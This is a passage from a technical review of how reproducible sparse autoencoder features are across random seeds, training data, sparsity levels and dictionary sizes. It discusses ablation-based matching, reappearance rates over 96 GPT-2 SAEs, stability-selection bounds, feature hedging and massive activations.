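| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
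| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Chance can't explain these results. When Li matched features with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. In a third control, with SAEs trained on Gaussian noise, one pair passed in one of the two settings tested.

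Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many other pairs above this cutoff failed, including 208 of 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. A count like Paulo and Belrose's can therefore include many features whose removal has a clearly different effect in the other SAE.

Li's formula for the error at the edited layer helps explain why. On each token, the first feature adds its activation $z$ times its decoder direction, and its match adds $z'$ times its own. The squared difference between these contributions, summed over all tokens and divided by the squared size of the first, is

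$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the size of the second list relative to the first. If the features are equally strong ($r = 1$) and both cosines are 0.9, the error is

$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.38$$

which is above the limit of 0.25, even though 0.9 would normally count as a close match. With $r = 1$, both cosines would have to be about 0.935 to pass.

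Adjusting the strength does not help much. For given cosines, the error is lowest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if its activations match perfectly. To keep its error within 0.25 at this layer, a pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.87.

With the same limit of 0.25, the error at the edited layer incorrectly predicted the result at the output for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on encoder and decoder cosines, with cutoffs Li had fitted in a separate setting, was wrong for 57 to 86. The layer error also takes much less computation, since it doesn't require running the rest of the model for every pair. But one pair repeatedly passed at the layer and failed at the output, with errors of 0.178 and 0.451 on new images. Li therefore recommends the layer error for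 screening and the full test when the final effect matters.

A feature might also fail because the other SAE has split it into several. Li replaced the matched feature with a weighted combination of all features in the other SAE. This raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, for example from 1,790 to 1,852 in the last setting, so splitting explains few of the failures.

The differences between the settings are harder to interpret. The setting with the lowest pass rate, 12 percent, also had by far the most active features per token, so the low rate may reflect a lack of sparsity as well as the layer. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images and did not test language models. The error is relative to the size of the first effect, so a pair can pass even if neither feature has much influence on the output.

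A feature that passes with one seed may fail with another. Of the 640 features sampled in each setting, 50 (8%), 211 (33%) and 368 (57%) passed with their matches in all four other SAEs.

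## Ninety-six autoencoders trained on GPT-2

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether a feature in one reappears in the other. To estimate how often each feature reappears, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. The activations came from the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their initial weights.

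They chose one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. The reappearance rate of feature $i$ is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

where $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in SAE $k$. The average rate was about 0.75, a mixture of many features that returned in nearly every SAE and a smaller group that returned in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). About 52 percent of the features were stable and 10 percent unstable.

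The large number of seeds makes these labels much more dependable. Suppose a feature returns in 80 percent of all possible runs. With only two other SAEs, there is a 64 percent chance that it returns in both and looks perfectly stable. With 95, its chance of reaching the 0.95 cutoff is about 1 in 100,000.

The rate uses only decoder directions, which do not determine when a feature is active. Li showed this by copying SAEs and moving the encoder weights from one feature to another. Each pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed the ablation test. Matches between unaltered SAEs seem to be much better. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest feature reached at most 0.03.

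### What stable and unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable features separately from the SAE's reconstruction to see how much each group contributes. Stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it considerably. GPT-2's prediction loss showed the same pattern when the model continued from the reduced reconstruction.

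This result arises partly because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so a run is more likely to find a direction that improves reconstruction a lot than one that hardly affects it. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. This made fewer features unstable but substantially reduced the explained variance. The small effect of unstable features is therefore a reason to give them low priority, but it does not show that they are false.

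The two groups also respond to different kinds of text. A language model, Qwen3-32B, explained each feature and tested the explanation on other passages, much as in the study by Heap and colleagues. Perfect explanation scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of explanations for unstable features and 11.3 percent for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 percent. One unstable feature responded to words that begin with "Tor", and one stable feature to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of another 100 into the two groups.

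The unstable features may be a distinct kind. Among features that returned in 5 to 10 percent of the SAEs, "phrase" already appeared in 20.5 percent of explanations. The cutoff for stable features looks more arbitrary, since "phrase" was about as common just below it (31.3 percent) as above it. Unlike the removal test, this comparison did not adjust for how often the features are active, so rarity may explain some of the contrast.

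### Other designs, longer training and a random network

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with other SAE designs on the same layer. HierarchicalTopK, the only new one here, trains a single dictionary to reconstruct the activations at several sparsity levels.

| SAE | Active features per token (L0) | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
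| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

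ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose rather than Song and colleagues. But they also reconstructed the activations less accurately, and Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off is not strict, because JumpReLU with 93 active features explained as much variance as TopK with 80 and had a third as many unstable features. Within TopK, allowing more active features improved reconstruction but made the dictionary less stable.

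Instability also varied with the model and the layer. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, the share of unstable features ranged from 0.5 percent in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B to 21.9 percent in layer 4 of GPT-2. In layer 7 of GPT-2, 8.0 percent of features were unstable and 44.7 percent were stable. These figures differ from those in the table above, although the settings appear to be the same. Gerasimov and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so differences of a few percentage points deserve little weight.

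As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then leveled off at about 8 percent, while the stable share was still rising slowly. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that after very short training, the reconstruction can look finished while the directions from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

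When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, across a wide range of cosine cutoffs. Stability therefore distinguished the random network from the trained one, which interpretability scores alone could fail to do. But the unstable features may have tracked single tokens, which remain recognizable in a random network. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 features cannot give each its own feature, and SAEs trained from different seeds may have learned features for different tokens.

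### Subspaces that return without their features

An unstable feature could be missing from another SAE because that SAE does not represent the same part of the activations, or because it represents that part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the second case by studying all the unstable features of an SAE together.

They first measured how many dimensions the features occupy. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder directions and $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

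$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The effective rank equals $m$ when $m$ singular values are the same and the rest are zero. In samples of equal size, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 498 out of 768 dimensions, and the stable features had about 620.

The leading directions of one SAE's unstable features captured almost as much of another SAE's unstable features as they did of the first SAE's. The subspace therefore largely recurred across SAEs, even though the individual features did not. Taeb and colleagues' graded count of discoveries, which compares subspaces, would give partial credit for this.

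The overlap is less striking than it sounds, because 498 dimensions are most of the space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 65 percent of the squared length of any set of directions. The shared subspace might also reflect the activations in general, so it would help to know how well the leading directions of the stable features capture the unstable ones.

There is better evidence that unstable features occupy a particular region. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize them from their decoder directions in one SAE, and it worked almost as well in others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was between 0.67 and 0.73 for the two cutoffs they report. If a tenth of features were unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.18.

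### Twenty directions in one plane

To show that such a region can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, the rows of

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ UV \end{bmatrix}$$

The 80 rows of $D$ are unrestricted. $U$ has 20 rows and two columns, and $V$ has two rows, so the last 20 directions are all combinations of the same two vectors and lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight directions picked at random. TopK SAEs trained on these data recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly with every seed, but the reappearance rate for the 20 in the plane was only about 0.25.

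Directions that share a plane violate the spark condition in Song and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, because an SAE can also build the sum of two of them from other directions in the plane. On average, 1.6 of the 20 directions are active at once, so these ambiguous sums are common.

But rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees, so a random direction in the plane has a 25 percent chance of matching any given one. If every SAE placed 20 random directions there, 99.7 percent of features would have at least one match. The observed rate is 0.25, so either the learned directions also differ outside the plane, or the SAEs placed far fewer than 20 directions in it.

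The true directions could still be recovered from the SAE's errors. Let $h$ be an activation that contains one direction $g$ from the plane, and suppose that the SAE gets everything else right but uses a wrong direction $\hat g$. Its reconstruction $\hat h$ is then off by $g - \hat g$, so

$$h - \hat h + \hat g \approx g$$

Gerasimov and colleagues computed this vector for every activation with exactly one active unstable feature. They grouped the results into 20 clusters and used the cluster averages as new decoder directions, which matched the true ones much better. The method required knowing that there were 20 directions to find. When they retrained the encoder with the corrected directions fixed, the explained variance did not improve, so they could not have detected from reconstruction error that the new dictionary was closer to the true one.

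### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts in language models may have no single correct set of directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as days, years, colors and temperatures in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lie on a curve or curved surface, which they call a manifold. When they moved the activations along the curve from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the output token probabilities changed smoothly.

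An SAE can represent such a curve with a few features that are all active along the whole curve, or with features that are each active on one part of it. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues tested mixed the two approaches and used more features than the curve has dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some features tracked the decade, and others tracked the last digit and so were active for one year in every ten.

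SAEs trained from different seeds can divide the same curve in different places. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300. Both cover it equally well, but the closest features are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none match. With four evenly spaced features in each SAE, the closest ones would never be more than 45 degrees apart and would always match. A flat circle causes instability only when an SAE uses few features for it, but surfaces in more dimensions leave more room for mismatches.

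Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation of instability, but their evidence is about how an SAE divides a curve, not how SAEs differ across seeds. They found that patterns of joint activation revealed which features belonged to the same concept, while cosines between decoder directions did not. An analysis of decoder directions alone, like Gerasimov and colleagues', could therefore miss such groups.

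Other evidence suggests that shared subspaces explain only part of the instability. In Li's image models, replacing a match with a weighted combination of features from the other SAE seldom turned a failure into a success. Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbors in their own dictionary were more stable, although they had expected a crowded region to give each seed more choice and make its features less stable. The average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbors predicted stability with a score of 0.816, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding five more statistics from the same SAE raised the score to 0.869, which could spare researchers some retraining. These scores leave out features that returned in only one of the two other SAEs, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

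Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature in a real model comes from a shared subspace.

### A dictionary built from many runs

If the unstable features add little, a researcher could replace them with stable features from other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues went through the features of several SAEs in order and added each one to a pool unless it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a feature already there. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

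The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored higher on interpretability (0.850 compared with 0.818) and on accuracy with a single feature per task (0.673 compared with 0.656). The difference in accuracy is well below the 0.035 that Chanin's repeated runs suggest a reliable comparison needs. The new SAE scored slightly lower on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the two benchmarks with the most serious problems in Chanin's audit. During the brief training, some of its features shifted towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

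### Why the error bound does not carry over

A pool of candidates, a frequency for each and a high cutoff look a lot like stability selection. It is tempting to apply the bound from *Stability Selection*, which limits the expected number of false selections to $q^2/((2\pi - 1)p)$. For retrained SAEs, $q$ would be the dictionary size, because every feature in a dictionary counts as selected. If the pool is five times as large and the cutoff is 0.95, the bound is

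$$\frac{16{,}384^2}{0.9 \times 81{,}920} \approx 3{,}640$$

The anchor SAE has about 8,550 stable features, so even a valid bound of this size would allow more than 40 percent of them to be false.

The bound is not valid here, mainly because all 96 SAEs were trained on the same tokens. Stability selection varies the data, so a pattern that occurs in one sample by chance should often be missing from others. With shared data, every SAE can learn the same chance pattern. The reappearance rate therefore measures sensitivity to the initial weights but not to sampling noise. The estimate of that sensitivity is very precise because the seeds are independent.

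Training the SAEs on data in the same order may also raise the rate. Lim and colleagues, who also used a shared order, think it makes features easier to match, but they have not tested whether features remain stable when the order differs. Brzozowski and Chung compared three earlier studies and found that two varied only the initial weights and the third varied only the order of the data.

The bound also requires a fixed list of candidate features, but here the candidates come from the runs. Each additional SAE adds features that no other SAE has, which enlarges the pool and lowers the bound even though the stable features are no better than before.

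Finally, two features can match without being the same feature. With a cutoff of 0.7, feature A can match B and B can match C even though A and C are at right angles. It is then unclear whether the three are one candidate or two, and the count can depend on the order in which the researcher builds the pool. Accidental matches are less of a concern, since no pair reached the cutoff when Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries.

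### A version with a valid bound

The method of Shah and Samworth could give a valid bound if the researcher fixed the candidates first and varied the data:

1. Train one SAE on a first set of documents and freeze its 16,384 directions as the candidates.
2. Split a second set of documents at random into two halves.
3. Train an SAE on each half, with separate seeds and data orders. A candidate counts as selected if the new SAE has a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it.
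4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new splits, and keep the candidates selected in at least 95 percent of the new SAEs.

Each candidate now has a well-defined selection probability $p_k$, the chance that an SAE trained on half of the documents contains a match for it. The researcher would first have to remove duplicate pages, which are common in web text, to keep the two halves independent.

With a threshold of $\pi$, the expected number of listed candidates that have a selection probability of at most $\theta$ is then no more than

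$$\sum_{k:\,p_k \le \theta} \frac{p_k^2}{2\pi - 1} \le \frac{p\,\theta^2}{2\pi - 1}$$

For $\theta = 0.05$, the bound is $16{,}384 \times 0.0025 / 0.9$, or about 46. This would be a useful guarantee if the final list were about as long as the current list of stable features. With the usual choice of $\theta = q/p$, the bound would be too loose to be useful. If three quarters of the candidates returned in a typical run, as they did across seeds, it would be about 10,240, more than the number of stable features.

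Fifty splits would require 100 new SAEs, about as many as Gerasimov and colleagues trained. The guarantee would cover only features that SAEs rarely find in fresh data.

### Errors that every seed repeats

In the abstract of their ICML paper, Gerasimov and colleagues call stability a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The experiment with a random GPT-2 supports using stability as a null check. Its use as a faithfulness filter is harder to defend, because the training method can lead every seed to the same wrong feature.

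*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an error of this kind. Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length one, and that "dog" is active only if "animal" is. An SAE with room for one feature must choose a direction at some angle $\varphi$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. If a share $c$ of the animals are dogs, the average squared error with the best possible activations is

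$$(1 - c)\sin^2\varphi + c\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi)$$

This is lowest when $\tan 2\varphi = 2c/(1 - c)$. If half the animals are dogs, the best angle is about 32 degrees, so the SAE learns a mixture of the two concepts. There is only one minimum, so every successful run finds the same mixture, and its reappearance rate is 1. Different data with the same share of dogs would give the same mixture, so the version with a valid bound would keep the feature too. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) attributes a related error to an L0 that is too low.

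More seeds cannot reveal such a mistake, but a larger dictionary might. In *Feature Hedging*, an SAE with enough latents to represent every feature learned the true directions even though the features were correlated.

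## Changing the training data, the sparsity level and the dictionary size

Besides the seed, a researcher training a dictionary chooses how much text to use and where to get it, how many features may be active at once, and how many features to train. A feature that reflects something about the language model should still appear after reasonable changes to any of these.

### Training on one percent of the data

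Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained reference SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B over 500 million tokens of web text. For the smaller runs, they kept a random 1, 5 or 10 percent of those activations.

Reconstruction was only slightly worse with less training data. The measure, loss recovered, is 1 if the language model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the original activations, and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 with 16,384 features and an L0 of 80 scored 0.979 when trained on 5 million tokens and 0.987 when trained on 500 million.

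The features took much longer to settle. The table shows the share of features that had a match in the reference SAE under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule for encoder and decoder directions:

| Model and SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
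| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens from different seeds would also disagree about many features, so a perfect score is not a fair target. However, the percentages may be higher than independent runs would give, because the SAEs probably shared a starting dictionary, the problem that Brzozowski and Chung found with archetypal SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list from Gemma 2, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. One of the same-numbered pairs had an average cosine below 0.2. The feature responded to the word "average" in the small SAE and to mathematical formatting in the reference.

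The paper also leaves unclear how long the small runs trained. It says that every run had the same number of training steps and that each activation was used only once. Both can't be true for a small run with only 5 million activations, which would last about 2,400 steps at the stated batch size, compared with 244,000 for the reference. If the small runs stopped early, some of the missing matches are due to short training instead of too little data.

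### Four conditions for recovering the same features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove when a smaller sample should lead to the same dictionary. Let $D_1$ hold the decoder directions learned from the full data, scaled to length one, and $D_q$ those learned from a random share $q$. The distance between the dictionaries is

$$\min_P \|D_1 - D_q P\|_F$$

where $P$ ranges over all ways to renumber the features and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For any fixed $q$, this distance tends to zero as the total amount of data grows, provided that four conditions hold:

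1. **Common objective.** Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss, and give every kind of activation the same weight.
2. **Statistical consistency.** The average loss on each sample approaches the loss over all possible activations, for every setting of the SAE's weights at once.
3. **Optimization consistency.** Training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
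4. **Identifiability.** All SAEs with the lowest possible overall loss have the same features, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

The proof bounds how far a trained SAE can be from the best one. Let $R$ be its loss over all possible activations, $R^*$ the lowest possible value, $a$ the largest gap between the sample loss and the overall loss, and $\eta$ the amount by which training misses the lowest sample loss. Then

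$$R \le R^* + 2a + \eta$$

Statistical and optimization consistency make $a$ and $\eta$ shrink to zero. If a dictionary stayed different, its loss would, by identifiability, stay above $R^*$ by a fixed margin. The inequality rules this out once $a$ and $\eta$ are small enough.

Random sampling satisfies the common-objective condition, and statistical consistency is plausible with enough varied text. The other two conditions are doubtful, because if both held, SAEs trained from different seeds would also converge on one dictionary as the data grew. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features instead stopped falling at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data is enough, and it doesn't apply to changes in L0 or dictionary size, because these change the objective.

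### Many ways to build one direction

Identifiability can fail in a very simple way. In the middle layers of many language models, a few activations are enormous, often those of the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction $v$ accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the ten models they studied. An SAE can represent this direction with one feature, but it can also use two:

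$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both features activate at $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is $av$. With $\theta = 60$ degrees, a second SAE could replace $u$ with a direction $u'$ perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$, and reconstruct $av$ just as well. Each of its two features would have a cosine of 0.25 with each of the first SAE's features, so none would match.

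These features look important when removed one at a time. At 60 degrees, removing either one causes as much squared error as removing both, because nothing then cancels the other's component along $u$. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them raised the prediction loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. This complicates using ablation to decide which features to trust.

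The opposite error, in which features match only because both point along $v$, was much rarer. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK, which discourages large canceling activations, the share of top features with a match rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. When they then removed the part along $v$ from the matched directions of one pair of SAEs, the share of matches above 0.7 fell only from 96 to 88 percent, so most of the agreement did not depend on $v$.

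Only about 1 percent of features were of this canceling kind, and removing $v$ from the SAE's input left the overall share of matches between 44 and 68 percent. The problem therefore explains little of the general instability across seeds, but it does inflate reconstruction scores. An SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside $v$.

Whether the data include the first position of each text can matter. Leaving it out reduced the share of variance along $v$ from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Ghosh and colleagues removed start-of-text tokens and extreme activations before training, so their results are probably less affected.

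### Where the text comes from

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable because their training text is unfamiliar to the language model. They generated training text with each model itself, starting from only the start-of-text marker. They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each kind of text and counted decoder matches with a cosine of at least 0.7.

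In Pythia 2.8B, 29 percent of features matched when the training data was the model's own text, compared with 22 percent for two collections of instructions and answers and 13 percent for a third. This fits the hypothesis, but in Pythia 1.4B the model's own text and two of the three instruction collections all gave 71 percent. Ordinary web text gave at least as many matches in most comparisons. In each of five other models, the model's own text gave fewer matches than the Pile, a large mixed collection, and in four of them it also gave fewer than the web collection FineWeb. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text was not varied enough.

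With only one pair of seeds per comparison, small differences mean little. Scores varied much more between models, from 71 percent in Pythia 1.4B to about 10 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the training settings differed too. The Llama SAEs used less than a third of the learning rate, so slow training may account for some of their low score. Both SAEs in each pair were trained on the same kind of text, so the experiment does not test whether a feature learned from web pages would reappear in an SAE trained on instructions.

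The choice of activations matters even when the text stays the same. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as far apart as possible. The spread-out samples gave higher interpretability scores in 79 percent of comparisons but worse reconstruction. They contained too many large activations. In Gemma 2, the average activation length in the smallest sample was 29 percent above normal. Sampling this way breaks the common-objective condition, so it need not lead to the same features as random sampling, even with unlimited data.

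### Too few active features

An L0 that is too low can make the wrong features the best solution. Suppose again that the "animal" and "dog" directions are perpendicular, with 40 percent of tokens containing only "animal" and another 40 percent containing both. This time the SAE has room for two features but can use only one per token. With the correct directions, it loses one concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. If it replaces "dog" with a feature that points along the sum of the two directions, it reconstructs every token perfectly.

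*Sparse but Wrong* proves a version of this for any two perpendicular features that sometimes occur together. It also proves that, when L0 is too low, even small changes to the correct dictionary can reduce the error, so training that starts at the correct dictionary can still move away from it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five perpendicular directions, each active on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first direction had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They started another SAE at the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK sets the average L0. Its features for the other four directions each took on some of the first direction. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative amount of it, and without correlations there was no mixing. The researchers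 give the example of a language model whose feature for French poetry might include a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

A larger test had 50 directions and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every feature, yet the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many features remained correct. Lowering L0 to 11 during training led to the correct features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong.

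*Sparse but Wrong* proposes choosing L0 using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions, which can be computed without knowing the true directions. Mixed features share components, which raises this average, and in the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of features also predicted labels best when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

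The evidence from language models is indirect, since good label prediction does not show that the directions are correct. In one layer of Gemma 2, the average cosine was also nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200, so it is better for ruling out low values than for finding the right one. There may be no single right value, since in another layer some features seemed less mixed at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

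If the argument is right, seed stability is a poor way to choose L0, because a mixture of features can also be stable across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found more stable TopK features at an L0 of 32 than at 80, but that result alone doesn't show that 32 is the better setting.

### What extra features are used for

In the simplest model, each concept corresponds to one feature, and an SAE with $N$ features learns the $N$ most common concepts. A larger SAE then learns the same features, plus others for rarer concepts.

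Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examine what happens when concepts form curves or surfaces, which an SAE can cover with more and more features. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a concept covered by $n$ features is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

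$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about 6.3 times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single common curved concept, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts and used its remaining features for finer pieces of the curved concept.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In their experiments, SAEs kept dividing a circle into finer pieces, but extra features soon stopped helping when the points also varied in their distance from the center. They think the second case may be more realistic.

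A larger dictionary can also break up concepts that the smaller one represented well. Researchers call it feature splitting when several narrow features replace a broad one. In a related problem, absorption, the broad feature remains but has gaps. A feature for words that begin with S might stay inactive on "short" because the feature for "short" already includes that information. Ghosh and colleagues report absorption for SAEs trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2, where lower values are better:

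| SAE | 16,384 features, L0 ≈ 80 | 16,384 features, L0 ≈ 160 | 65,536 features, L0 ≈ 80 | 65,536 features, L0 ≈ 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 9.3% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 7.7% |
| JumpReLU | 13.5% | 4.8% | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| Matryoshka | 0.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

For BatchTopK and JumpReLU, absorption rose with dictionary size and fell with L0. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, had little absorption throughout. This makes sense because the smallest dictionary needs broad features to reconstruct the activations on its own.

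Dictionary size and L0 should change together, because the best L0 depends on the dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 features for their 50 synthetic directions, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. Comparing two dictionary sizes at the same L0 may put one of them at a disadvantage.

### When each setting produces new variables

Stability selection can combine results from a range of penalties because the candidate variables, such as genes, are the same at every $\lambda$. But changing the sparsity of an SAE produces new features, so a researcher needs a rule for matching features across SAEs before counting how often each one recurs.

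The usual cosine cutoff of 0.7 can be too low for matching features across sparsity levels. In the "animal" and "dog" example, the mixed feature has a cosine of 0.707 with the true "dog" direction, so the two would count as the same feature. Comparing when they are active would not separate them, because both are active on exactly the tokens that contain "dog". But removing the mixed feature also removes "animal", and Li's formula for the difference between two ablations gives an error of 1, four times the limit of 0.25.

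One-to-one matching can be too strict when the dictionary size changes. Suppose a small SAE covers a circle with four evenly spaced features and a large one covers it with 24. Each of the 24 is within 45 degrees of one of the four, so all of them pass the cutoff if several can share a partner. With one-to-one matching, at most four can pass. Allowing shared partners tests whether the small SAE covers the same region, while one-to-one matching tests whether it divides that region in the same way.

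Matching features only between adjacent sparsity levels is risky because a chain of matches can link orthogonal features, as can also happen across seeds. Comparing every level with one fixed dictionary is safer.

The version of stability selection for retrained SAEs that has a valid bound can include several sparsity levels. On each half of the documents, the researcher would train one SAE per level and count a frozen candidate as selected only if it has a match at every level. The earlier bound of about 46 rarely selected candidates still holds, because each candidate gets a single yes or no on each half and the halves remain independent. But five levels and 50 splits would require 500 SAEs, which would take 250 days on one processor at 12 hours each.

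The range of sparsity levels also needs care, because the correct "dog" feature may be missing at an L0 that is too low, and a strict matching rule would then discard it. The average cosine between decoder directions could help exclude such levels beforehand.

For a claim about labels, a researcher can freeze one dictionary and vary only the penalty of the classifier that selects among its features. No matching is needed because each feature stays the same across the whole range of penalties, as the riboflavin genes did. But the result applies only to the L0 and dictionary size of that SAE.

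## Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

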